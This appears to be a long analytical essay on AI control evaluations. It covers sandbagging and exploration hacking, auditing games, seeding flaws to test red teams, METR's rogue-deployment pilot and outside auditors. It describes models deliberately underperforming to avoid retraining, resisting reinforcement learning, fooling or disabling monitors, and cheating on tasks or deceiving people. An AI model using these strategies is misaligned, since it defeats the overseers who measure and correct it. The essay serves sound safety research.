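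Dependence can also undermine an argument that an attack is unlikely to succeed because several steps must all succeed. Suppose that sabotage has to get past a monitor and then a human reviewer, and that each misses 1% of it in separate tests. Multiplying the two rates to conclude that 0.01% gets past both assumes that the misses are independent. If they share a hidden cause, such as a type of flaw that neither recognises, the true figure could be 1%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a mathematical version of this case and note that testing the steps separately doesn't check for a shared cause.

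### Many small judgements or a few large ones

A monitor makes so many judgements that a developer can usually collect enough test cases to use the rule of three. The developer can plant 3,000 varied acts of sabotage among ordinary transcripts, and if the monitor flags them all, its miss rate for sabotage of that sort is below about 0.1%. This test measures honest mistakes well but, like any competence score, is weak evidence that the monitor won't deliberately stay silent about sabotage it notices.

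The developer has to rely on the red team to test for deliberate silence, and a large number of runs can be misleading. Repeating one attack 3,000 times without success shows that this attack works less than about 0.1% of the time, but it shows very little about a different attack. Running thirty different attacks 100 times each would usually be a better use of the same budget, even though 100 failures would only show that each attack works less than about 3% of the time.

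An auditor makes too few important judgements for a count of its successes to establish a low miss rate. If a company gave its auditing agent 20 flagship-sized models with planted flaws and the agent reported every flaw, the rule of three would still put the 95% upper bound on its miss rate at about one in seven. Lowering that bound to 1% would take 300 such audits without a miss. The evidence therefore has to come from a small number of trials that would very probably expose a bad auditor, and those are the hardest trials to design.

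Approving an auditor also takes more evidence than approving a monitor, because a false report on a flagship model can do more harm than a missed flag. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) borrows from aerospace the principle that safety claims should require more stringent evidence when the outcomes they rule out are more severe. Suppose that Kaur's ratio L, the harm of a wrong approval relative to that of a delay, is 100 for a monitor and 10,000 for an auditor, and that the developer again starts from a 30% chance of a workable attack. The developer then needs 5.4 bits of evidence for the monitor and 12.1 for the auditor. An unsuccessful campaign with an 80% detection rate supplies 2.3 bits, so three independent ones would be enough for the monitor and six for the auditor.

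The shared cause sets a much harder condition than having to run six campaigns instead of three. However many campaigns it runs, the developer cannot reach 5.4 bits unless it can first put the chance that the model held back in all of them below about 2.3%. For the auditor's 12.1 bits, that chance has to be below about 0.023%.

Limiting the monitor's role is the easier way to close the gap. If the monitor can approve only changes that an engineer can easily undo, a wrong approval might do only ten times as much harm as a delay. The developer then needs 2.1 bits of evidence, and a single campaign with an 80% detection rate is enough.

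## Whether the model hid its ability during the test

In the earlier example, the developer's estimate of the probability that a workable attack existed could never fall below 9.7%, because there was a 25% chance that the model had held back in every red-team campaign. The developer therefore has to find out whether the model is holding back or, failing that, make it stop.

A developer tests the same model as an attacker and as a monitor, and hidden ability can mislead the developer in both tests. If the model underperforms as an attacker, the safeguards look stronger than they are. If it underperforms as a monitor, the developer may reject a monitor it could have used. Or the model may score well enough to be chosen while missing one kind of sabotage that it could have caught, which leaves a gap nobody knows about.

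Suppose a new model works as a coding agent and can get sabotage past every safeguard other than the monitor in 20% of attempts. When the red team directs it to attempt sabotage, it holds back and succeeds in only 2% of attempts. As a monitor, it could catch 90% of sabotage but catches only 60% in tests. The company therefore uses an older trusted model, which catches 65%, as the monitor instead. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that the monitor's misses are independent of the other safeguards' misses.

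| | Agent gets past the other safeguards | Monitor misses it | Sabotage succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company believes | 2% | 35% | 0.7% |
| What is true | 20% | 35% | 7% |
| With the new model monitoring at full ability | 20% | 10% | 2% |

The company underestimates the danger by a factor of ten. If it could have got the new model to monitor in earnest, it also missed a chance to cut the danger by more than two-thirds. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) names monitoring as an ability that a model might withhold, because developers could use that ability to detect the model's misalignment or restrict the model.

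### Why a low score is hard to interpret

*Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is underperformance relative to a model's true ability, which may be unknown. In its experiment, an answer counted as sandbagging only if it was wrong and a second model, after reading the whole transcript, judged the error deliberate. That method depends on models writing down their reasons.

Psychologists have a similar problem with patients who may be faking an impairment. On a test with two options per question, someone who can't answer should still get about half right by guessing. A score far below half suggests the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this idea to small language models and found that models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. Their scores may not fall below chance,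 so the method can miss them. The method is even less useful for testing an attacker, because there is no score to expect from guessing when the task is to sabotage a company's code.

### A blind test of detection

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) describes a contest to see whether people could spot models that hide their ability, or "sandbag". Researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI ran the contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models: two that did worse on some tests than they could have, and three benign ones. The blue team had to say which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

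Each sandbagging model had a password to prove that it still had the ability it was hiding. With the password in its input, the model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test. The benign models could score no more than 5 points below the models they came from. The red team also gave some models harmless oddities, such as switching languages in the middle of an explanation, so the blue team couldn't win by flagging anything strange. The tests included reasoning puzzles, programming, hacking exercises, advanced science questions and noughts and crosses.

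In a 40-hour trial game against simpler models, the blue team had caught one of the two sandbagging models by reading transcripts, become moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the benign ones.

The blue team did much worse in the final game. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but it couldn't train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models, and it classified two correctly.

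| Model | Truth | Blue team's confidence in sandbagging, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

Taylor and colleagues suspect that the blue team exaggerated its confidence, because to win it had to give a sandbagging model at least a 90% chance of sandbagging and a benign one at most 50%. But the blue team wrote in the first phase that "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Its one correct verdict, on Oak, was partly luck. Oak was holding back on the hacking exercises but not on the reasoning puzzles, yet the blue team was more confident that it was holding back on the puzzles (92%) than on the exercises (75%).

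The first result shows that a capable team with 160 hours can be confident in wrong answers. The methods weren't necessarily worse than guessing, though, because someone who tossed a coin for each model would get one or none right about 19% of the time.

Some of the mistakes came from the blue team's expectations. Yew was a padded copy of a small model that the team already had as a trusted reference. The padding made Yew look larger, so the team expected it to do better and found its ordinary failures suspicious. An AI agent reading transcripts for the team made a similar mistake with Baobab, whose accuracy of 49.9% it found suspiciously close to half. A company that lets an auditing agent look for sandbagging should expect false accusations like these.

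The blue team also tried many prompts, including Bible verses, to see whether any made a model suddenly perform better. Benign models often improved as much as the sandbagging ones, sometimes in response to text unrelated to the task.

Probes did better. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, in this case for signs of deception. Cedar's probe scores were correctly high on many tests. But the probes also reacted to harmless habits in Baobab, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on Cedar's scores.

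In the second phase, the team trained the suspect model on a single transcript of a stronger model solving a problem from a given test. Cedar's scores jumped, most of all on the tests where it had been hiding the most. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking exercises and so missed Oak. When the researchers trained Oak this way after the game, its score on those exercises rose by 35 points.

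### Why removal is easier than detection

One correct demonstration per test restored full performance in both sandbagging models. But benign models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and so did the trusted reference model on some of the reasoning puzzles. In noughts and crosses, most models reached almost 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and the demonstration showed a winning sequence of moves.

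This is acceptable to a developer who only wants to remove sandbagging, because the developer can train every model on good demonstrations without knowing which models were sandbagging. If a model that was not sandbagging improves, the developer still gets a better measurement of what that model can do, which is useful in its own right.

Detecting sandbagging is harder because the developer also has to work out why the score improved. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of models sandbag, and that training raises the scores of all of them, and of 20% of honest models, by at least 10 points. Out of 1,000 models, 240 would improve by that much, but only 50 of those, or about 21%, would have been sandbagging. The size of the improvement can also mislead. Oak gained 35 points from the demonstration but only 13 from its password, so a developer relying on the first gain would have concluded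 that Oak was hiding almost three times as much as it was.

Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training on the test task itself as the short-term remedy. *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, a post about the study, suggests doing this by default before evaluations where it is practical. It also gives reasons to keep working on detection, such as finding out whether models are scheming at all and checking that the training worked. In Balesni and colleagues' equation, removing sandbagging improves the estimate of the harm a scheming model could do, though the model may still have the same motive for hiding things. Detection would help to estimate whether the model will scheme.

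Removal could still help a control evaluation a great deal. In the earlier example, suppose training on demonstrations would stop the model from holding back in nine cases out of ten. The chance that it holds back in every campaign then falls from 25% to 2.5%, and the lowest estimate the developer can reach falls from 9.7% to about 1.1%. That is close to the 1% the developer needed when a wrong approval was 100 times as bad as a delay.

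The nine-in-ten figure is invented, and the auditing game included too few sandbagging models to estimate the real one. The training worked on both sandbagging models in the final game, but a method that fails on 78% of such models would still work on two out of two about 5% of the time.

### Where the demonstrations have to come from

Cedar held back on most tests, and training it on almost any one of them raised its scores on the others. Oak hid only one ability, and demonstrations from other tests didn't recover it. Training models to stop refusing harmful requests had recovered hidden abilities in some earlier studies, but it didn't do so for Cedar or Oak.

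The conditions matter as well as the task. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) studied small models that failed maths problems when the prompt said an audit was under way. In one run, demonstrations that included the audit notice raised the model's accuracy under audit from 4% to 24%, while demonstrations without the notice left it at 4% or less. The gain was only five questions out of 25. If the result holds up, a developer who doesn't know what makes a model hold back may train it under the wrong conditions and see no improvement.

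The same study shows that a detector can quickly stop working. One detector compared the models' written answers with and without the audit notice, and scored 0.978 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Attackers who knew how the detector worked then retrained the model. After two rounds of this, the detector scored 0.560, and the model was still hiding about 40 points of accuracy.

Soopal and colleagues also found that two of their detectors had failed to flag eight other models because the models weren't hiding their ability under the prompt the detectors used. A clean result on a model organism is uninformative unless the flaw is active in that test.

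Taylor and colleagues list several reasons why their results may not generalise. Training may remove sandbagging more easily when a model hides an ability behind a password than when it holds back for its own reasons. A model that was really scheming might adapt to the training. On the other hand, it might have to work out when and how to hold back, and its written reasoning could reveal this. The models in the game didn't need to reason about this because the red team had trained the behaviour in directly. Both sandbagging models came from the same open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and all the tests had clear right answers. There was only one blue team, and the two games covered ten models, which is too few to estimate how often any method works.

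### Training that depends on what the model tries

Training on demonstrations also requires someone who can demonstrate the task well. If nobody can, a developer can use reinforcement learning instead, as long as the developer can judge the results. The model then generates its own training examples, which makes exploration hacking possible.

A common form of reinforcement learning, called GRPO, has the model make several attempts at the same problem and compares their rewards. The training signal for attempt i is

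A_i = (R_i − μ) / (σ + ε)

where R_i is the attempt's reward, μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the model makes eight attempts, and a correct one earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If one attempt is correct, its signal is about +2.5 and each of the others gets about −0.35, so training pushes the model firmly towards the correct attempt. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and every signal is zero. The model learns nothing from that problem's rewards.

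A model that succeeds one time in four will produce at least one correct attempt in 90% of such groups. If it succeeds one time in a thousand, fewer than 1% of groups will contain a correct attempt to reinforce.

Exploration hacking is hard to recognise because real inability has the same effect. Jang and colleagues therefore define it formally by two conditions. First, on some of the training problems, the model almost never produces the behaviour that training is meant to strengthen. Second, the model is able to produce that behaviour, as shown by its success on a very similar prompt or after a small change to its weights.

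A model that avoids all success will show no progress, and its developers may conclude that it can't learn the task. A model could also improve a little and stop below the level that would worry anyone. This is more dangerous for a control evaluation, because the red team sees the training working and has less reason to suspect that the model could do better. Or a model could earn high rewards, but only in ways that preserve its existing aims.

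Jang and colleagues give the example of a model that deliberately fails to produce good safety monitors during training, so that people can't use it to supervise itself. Its developers would see a disappointing training run and might go back to a weaker monitor.

### Models that withstood the training

To test whether a model could resist in this way, Jang and colleagues built versions of Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, that underperformed on particular tasks. They then tried to recover the ability with reinforcement learning. On one programming task, a model that had only been told to underperform recovered within 100 training steps, while a version trained to underperform stayed well below its normal level for more than 500.

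Other versions held back only under certain conditions. One normally passed about 65% of the test cases for its programming problems, but only about 20% when the problem contained a sign of a safety evaluation. Reinforcement learning left its performance on problems with such a sign roughly unchanged, and it continued to do well on the others. In less thoroughly trained versions, reinforcement learning raised performance to two to three times its initial level.

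Another version answered biosecurity questions and could use a search tool. Although the training rewarded right answers, this version got worse when it saw a label marking an evaluation and improved only when the label was absent. The experiments used one form of reinforcement learning and one family of fairly small models, and the researchers say that stronger or more varied training might have recovered more of the models' ability.

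Supervised training on correct examples worked much better. It raised the biosecurity model's accuracy in the evaluation condition from 80% to 98% in 10 steps, which matched a comparison model that had never learned to hold back. The programming model returned to its normal level after about 100 steps, or about 80 for a less thoroughly trained version.

The examples for the programming model came from a smaller trusted model, which wrote good solutions whether or not the sign of an evaluation was present. This is encouraging for control because the developer didn't need to know what triggered the underperformance. But the trusted model was fairly good at the task and reasoned in much the same style as the programming model. A trusted model that solved only 5% of the problems would have supplied far fewer good examples.

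Monitors that could read these models' reasoning also caught them, which is unsurprising because the models wrote down that they intended to underperform. Monitors that saw only the models' actions and final answers could usually distinguish them from honest but weaker models, except on the biosecurity questions, where a monitor with only brief, general instructions couldn't do so reliably.

Adding random noise to a model's weights normally makes the model perform worse. But a moderate amount temporarily raised the programming model's performance in the condition where the model was holding back. In the biosecurity model, performance in that condition collapsed at a lower level of noise than in other conditions. A tester would need to know which of these effects to look for. Taylor and colleagues tried a similar method after their game and found that it couldn't reliably distinguish sandbagging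 from ordinary underperformance.

### What ordinary frontier models did

Both research groups used models they had built to underperform, and neither study shows that a deployed model does this unprompted. Jang and colleagues also examined how ordinary frontier models, most of them from 2025, reasoned about their training.

When the prompt told the models only that they were in reinforcement learning, they almost never underperformed to avoid being changed by the training. On biosecurity questions, they did so at an average rate of 0.2%. The average rose to 7.1% when the prompt also encouraged strategic thinking and spelled out a strategy of underperforming. Some models followed this suggestion much more readily than others. Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy fell by as much as 58 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 45.

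The rates were higher when models found the information for themselves. The researchers gave 12 models a neutral prompt and access to files about the training. With the fullest set of files, the models deliberately underperformed to avoid being trained in 23.3% of trials. With the barest set, they did so in 17.9% of trials (43 of 240), and Claude Sonnet 4 accounted for 16 of those 43.

Most of the models reasoned about their situation more often than they acted on that reasoning. When given the fullest set of files, Claude Opus 4.5 read them in 65% of trials, reasoned strategically about them in 45% and acted on it in 5%. Jang and colleagues conclude that these models could already think of the strategy and mostly lacked the inclination to carry it out. This is somewhat reassuring about the models they tested, but a developer can't assume that the next model will lack it too.

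The percentages could also be too high or too low. Claude Sonnet 4 classified all the responses, including its own, by reading the models' written reasoning, so it would not have counted a model that held back without writing down why. In a related experiment, some of the high scores came partly from models that were openly playing a role.

### What a red team can use

In the audit of frontier models, models with little information about their training mostly answered honestly, but some refused, and some knowingly gave wrong answers to dangerous questions because they thought the right answer might cause harm. A well-behaved model may do the same when a red team asks it to sabotage something. The red team can see a refusal, but if the model quietly writes a weak attack, the safeguards look strong even though the model wasn't scheming. A good alignment record therefore doesn't show that the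 red team saw the model's full ability, and may even be a reason to doubt that it did.

The most practical remedy is to train the attacking model on demonstrations before the test, using the same kind of task, prompts and tools as the test. This should recover much of the model's skill at attacks people have already thought of, but it can't show whether the model knows a better one. To look for a better attack, the red team has to let the model explore, which makes exploration hacking possible.

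Detailed scoring makes exploration hacking harder. Jang and colleagues found that models had more difficulty resisting training on problems with several test cases than on multiple-choice questions, because different attempts passed different cases and so earned different rewards. A red team could reward an attack for how innocent it looks on a scale such as AISI's 0 to 100, instead of only for getting past the monitor. Two failed attacks would then seldom earn the same reward, so training could reinforce the one that looked more innocent.

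Recovering a hidden ability to monitor should be easier, because the company can produce as many correct demonstrations as it needs by planting sabotage in transcripts. It can then train a copy of the model on them and deploy that copy. The main risk is that the model will do well on transcripts that look like its training data and continue to hold back on others. Taylor and colleagues raise this possibility for any training against sandbagging. Some of the demonstrations should therefore be real work transcripts with sabotage added.

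An auditing agent is a harder case, because nobody can write a perfect audit of a model whose flaws are unknown. A company can train the auditor on demonstrations made from model organisms, whose flaws are known, and hope that the training carries over to audits of real models. But an auditor might hold back only when it investigates its own successor, and training on other audits might not fix that, since Oak kept its one hidden ability after being trained on everything else.

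## How to tell whether the red team tried hard enough

A regulator usually can't repeat a control evaluation. The developer reports that its red team attacked for several weeks and failed, and the regulator has to judge whether a better team would have succeeded. Clymer and colleagues ask only that the red team be "sufficiently competitive" with the attacker, for example because better software around the model would improve its attacks only slightly. Nobody can prove that a red team meets this standard, but an outsider can look for signs that it doesn't.

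### Whether more effort still helps

The simplest check is whether the attacks were still improving when the red team stopped. If they were, it stopped too early. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an AISI test of hacking ability in which performance improved by up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Scores were still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI recommends describing such a result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

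For a control evaluation, this check needs a finer measure than the number of successes, because a team that never succeeds stays at zero even if its attacks are improving quickly. Suppose a monitor rates suspiciousness from 0 to 100 and flags everything rated 20 or higher, and two red teams have each worked for 400 hours without getting anything past it.

| Hours of work | Team A's lowest rating | Team B's lowest rating |
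|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62 | 62 |
| 100 | 52 | 51 |
| 200 | 42 | 50 |
| 400 | 32 | 50 |

Team A lowers the score by 10 points each time its hours double. At that pace, the score would be 22 after 800 hours and 12 after 1,600, so the team's failure at 400 hours is weak evidence about the monitor. Team B's progress has levelled off far from success.

Team B's result is more reassuring, but the team may simply have run out of ideas. A new tool can start the improvement again. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the *harness*, the software that runs the model and gives it tools, condensed the earlier part of the record and kept what the task still needed. A team without this feature could have seen scores level off and mistaken the harness's limit for the model's. Scores would also level off if the model deliberately limited its exploration to stop improving at a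 chosen level.

### Comparing teams and methods

A second red team that starts from scratch helps to show whether the safeguards or the first team's own limits determined its result. If the second team uses a different approach and gets about the same result, the safeguards are more likely to be the reason.

The overlap between two teams' findings can also be used to estimate how many weaknesses both missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Suppose that in an early round, while the safeguards still have many flaws, one team finds 12 weaknesses and another finds 10, with 8 in common. The second team found two-thirds of the first team's weaknesses, so it probably found about two-thirds of all the weaknesses, which would put the total at 15. Together the teams found 14, so about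 one is left. If they had only 4 in common, the same reasoning would give a total of 30, with 12 still to find.

This estimate is too low if both teams think alike, because they will find the same weaknesses and miss the same ones. Two teams that trained in the same place and read the same papers may agree closely for that reason. Developers also have few teams to choose from, because few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The Forum also says that assessors often differ in how they design their research, so two teams may disagree because they ran different tests. OpenAI advises evaluators who compare models to keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, which makes sense for comparing red teams too.

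An outsider can also check whether different elicitation methods agree. A team might try better prompts, a better harness, supervised training on demonstrations, and reinforcement learning. If the attacks are about equally good with each method, then the choice of method is less likely to be holding the model back. Clymer and colleagues consider it strong evidence that a model lacks an ability if supervised training fails to bring it out, at least for the strategies in the training examples. They give less weight to a failure of reinforcement learning.

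Elicitation methods can agree because they share a mistake. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated from its tests that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had cheated on some of the tasks, and without those successes the estimate dropped to about 6 hours. Different methods would all have produced inflated estimates if the same scorer had graded them.

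In a control evaluation, the more dangerous mistake is a broken test. If a file is missing or a tool is unreliable, every attack may fail, and the safeguards will look effective even if they do nothing. The red team can largely rule this out by showing that the same attacks succeed with the safeguards off.

Comparing the model's attacks after careful prompting with its attacks after training on good examples is especially useful. If training makes the model only slightly better, the prompts had probably already brought out most of its ability. The model is also less likely to have been holding back, since demonstrations restored hidden abilities in the sandbagging game. A large gain shows that the results from prompting alone were too low, whatever the reason.

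But a small gain can also mean that the training was poor. The demonstrations have to suit the model as well as come from a capable source. In an example from Balesni and colleagues, a model can solve physics problems by deriving an exact answer or by writing a simulation, and it is much better at simulations. If all the demonstrations are derivations, training will push the model towards its weaker method.

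Long tasks add another difficulty because, after a few steps, a model is responding to its own earlier work, which may look quite different from the demonstrations. Balesni and colleagues consider it an open question whether an advanced model could use this difference to keep holding back.

### Planting weaknesses for the team to find

An outsider learns more from a test with known answers. Software engineers have used such tests since at least 1972, when Harlan Mills of IBM described *error seeding*. As *Software Quality* explains it, one member of a test team plants a known number of faults in a program, and the others look for as many faults as they can. Mills assumed they would find the same proportion of the real faults as of the planted ones.

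In an exercise from *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, a Simon Fraser University course page, testers find 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 real ones. If they also found 73% of the real faults, there were 300 in total, and 81 remain.

To test a red team, somebody outside it could weaken a copy of the safeguards in 20 places, confirm that each change lets an attack through, and keep the changes secret from the team. If the team finds 16 of them, its detection rate is about 80%.

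Twenty is a small sample, so the team may have been lucky or unlucky. The 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from roughly 56% to 94%. A team that finds 56% of such weaknesses on average would find 16 or more out of 20 only about one time in forty, and a team that finds 94% would find 16 or fewer about as rarely. For the developer who began with a 30% chance that a workable attack existed, a failed campaign would lower that to about 16% at the lower detection rate and about 2.5% at the higher one.

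Planting more weaknesses would narrow the interval. If the team found 160 out of 200, the interval would run from about 74% to 85%, but inventing and checking 200 realistic weaknesses would be a large project in itself.

Mills's method for estimating how many real faults remain doesn't work when testers find no real faults. It scales up from the number they found, so its estimate is zero even if they also missed 18 of the 20 planted faults. A developer whose red team finds nothing should therefore use the planted faults only to estimate the detection rate, and combine that rate with a separate estimate of how likely it was, before the search, that a workable attack existed.

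The detection rate may also be too high, because planted weaknesses can be easier to find than real ones. The person who plants them can use only ideas that people have already had, and the red team may well have thought of them too. Each planted weakness comes with an attack that its author has tried, while a real one may require combining several harmless-looking features in a way nobody has considered. By the final round, the blue team has repaired the easy weaknesses, so any that remain are ones the earlier rounds missed. A team that knows there are weaknesses to find will also keep looking when it might otherwise have given up. If the red team finds real weaknesses only half as often as planted ones, its true detection rate is 40%, which is outside the confidence interval because the interval accounts only for chance.

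Someone who plants weaknesses to challenge a red team may instead make them too obscure. Andrews and colleagues (2005) compared planted faults with real ones in programs whose real faults were known. Faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones, while faults that software generated by making small, systematic changes to the code were similar to real ones.

The blue team's list of past repairs may be the best source of realistic weaknesses. The developer can undo some of these repairs in the copy and see whether a new red team finds the weaknesses again. These weaknesses are at least real, although somebody has already managed to find them.

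The same approach works for elicitation. Before the main test, an outsider can give the red team model organisms with hidden abilities, mixed with ordinary models, and see whether the team can bring the abilities out. If it can't, nobody should accept its claim to have seen another model's full ability. Success supports the claim only for similar ways of hiding an ability, and only if the team puts as much work into the real model. For example, success after three weeks on the model organisms doesn't show that three days is enough for the model about to be deployed.

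Reading a model's reasoning may make a good result less reassuring. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates models for scheming, let GPT-5.5 understand that high scores might lead its developers to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered almost everything correctly, so it didn't seem to be sandbagging. But in 52% of these samples, and in none of the comparison samples, Apollo found at least moderate signs that the model suspected an alignment test, so it may have answered honestly because it recognised the test.

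An outsider can apply these checks only with enough information. OpenAI recommends that a report state which claim the test supports, exactly which system the evaluators tested, what budget they had and how they elicited the model's ability. The report should also describe how they looked for cheating, sandbagging and refusals, and what they did about any they found. The number of refusals is very important in a control evaluation, because an attack the model declined to attempt doesn't test the safeguards.

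It is easier to tell whether a red team tried hard enough when the model under test is a monitor. Software can score thousands of attacks on a monitor's ratings, enough to show whether the attacks are still improving. When the model is an auditing agent, each attack is a whole report, and people have to read it to judge whether it would have misled them. A red team that manages 30 such attacks in a month will find it hard to tell whether its attacks have stopped improving or it has just had bad luck.

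### Who the red team answers to

A skilled red team may have little reason to succeed, because finding a flaw can delay a release its employer wants. Balesni and colleagues suggest tying part of the team's pay to the flaws it finds, with larger rewards for more serious ones. They also suggest keeping its pay independent of the company's success, for instance by giving members no stock options, and including outsiders such as government institutes or specialist organisations.

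Balesni and colleagues suggest different incentives for the blue team. Its members could hold company stock so that they care about the company's long-term interests. Part of their pay could depend on how few rounds they need before the red team gives up, or on how few incidents occur over several years of real use. The company could also withhold some details of successful attacks from them, so that they have to fix the general problem rather than just block the last attack. Balesni and colleagues don't think anyone has yet worked out how to get these incentives right.

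A blue team paid to finish quickly has a reason to dispute good attacks, and a red team paid for each flaw it finds has a reason to exaggerate small ones. The judge has to settle the resulting disputes, so the judge needs to be as independent as the red team. A judge who reports to the person in charge of the release could make any system pass by ruling the best attacks unfair.

Paying red teams for the flaws they find seems to conflict with some advice on independence. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter in September 2026 calling for evaluators inside AI companies to be "meaningfully independent". Under the letter's minimum conditions, evaluators cannot be owned by AI companies, do other significant business with them, or receive any payment that depends on the findings.

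Taken literally, the last condition forbids a bonus for finding flaws. The two proposals are compatible if one team looks for flaws and someone else gives the overall verdict on whether a model is safe. A team that earns more by finding flaws is more believable when it reports none, and a judge can check any flaws it does report. The person who gives the overall verdict should receive the same fee whatever the verdict, because a verdict is harder to check than a reported flaw.

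Anthropic's first choice of evaluator doesn't fit the letter's conditions well. It chose the consulting company Accenture and is paying for the work directly, although it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already ran a joint business group. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but AFP reports that critics still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

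Outside evaluators also depend on employees to tell them where to look. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, helped write the paper that proposed these incentives for red teams. They believe OpenAI dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, such fear would make an outside red team less effective, and the team's report might not show that.

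### METR's pilot with four companies

The broadest outside assessment so far, which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes as a pilot, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and non-public information about what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one after the companies decided which non-public information it could disclose.

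METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents that run on their own without people's knowledge or permission. Like Delaney and colleagues, it divided the question into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one very hard to detect or stop.

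METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives more of the reasoning:

- **Means.** Where progress was cheap to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. They could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort by the company to shut it down.
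- **Motive.** On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits in order to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.
- **Opportunity.** The companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality, and it was possible to disable or fool them. The most advanced models still needed written reasoning for hard tasks, so METR thought that monitoring their reasoning would probably work.

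When assessing motive, METR gave little weight to benchmarks of how models tend to behave and to staged demonstrations of misalignment. It relied more on incidents, the incentives that training created and the companies' own red-teaming. This is sensible, because a model may recognise a staged test.

METR disclosed that its agreements let any company leave without public notice at any time before the company approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore wouldn't know if a fifth company had taken part and withdrawn after seeing an embarrassing private report. The agreements also let companies redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some of the details removed in this way supported METR's main claims.

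METR also acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with the companies influenced its decisions. It objected to redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. But the companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements, and METR stands by its conclusions.

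These limits matter more for choosing between companies than for judging how dangerous the agents were in general. METR's main conclusion was unflattering, so it is hard to argue that the companies had arranged a favorable one. The age of the result is a bigger problem. METR expected rogue deployments to become much harder to stop within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, so the spring result is not good evidence about the models that companies run in December.

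The Straits Times reports in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* that METR and Redwood Research have since looked more closely at OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups have not verified this.

### Outside auditors by 31 December

Outside assessment is about to become more common. On 3 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House announced dates for carrying out an accord that six companies had signed in September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed that by 31 December they would form internal teams and hire outside auditors to monitor model safety. They committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027,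 and "will aim" to have independent board committees meet by then to review compliance.

The accord isn't legally binding and has no penalties. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* says the auditors are supposed to assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. That could include a control evaluation, but the accord names no auditors and sets no technical standard for what they must test. TNOnline's *EUA* adds that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and that they stressed the importance of developing standards for the audits.

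Two of the six companies had already announced outside evaluators. Anthropic had an agreement with Accenture. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and that OpenAI said the work supported its commitments under the accord.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows how detailed such terms can be. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. One claim they will assess is that strong evaluations and red-teaming do not lead OpenAI's models to subvert oversight. OpenAI may ask them to redact confidential information, including evidence behind their conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. They can explain how any redactions affect their conclusions. They may publish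 what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, they can say so.

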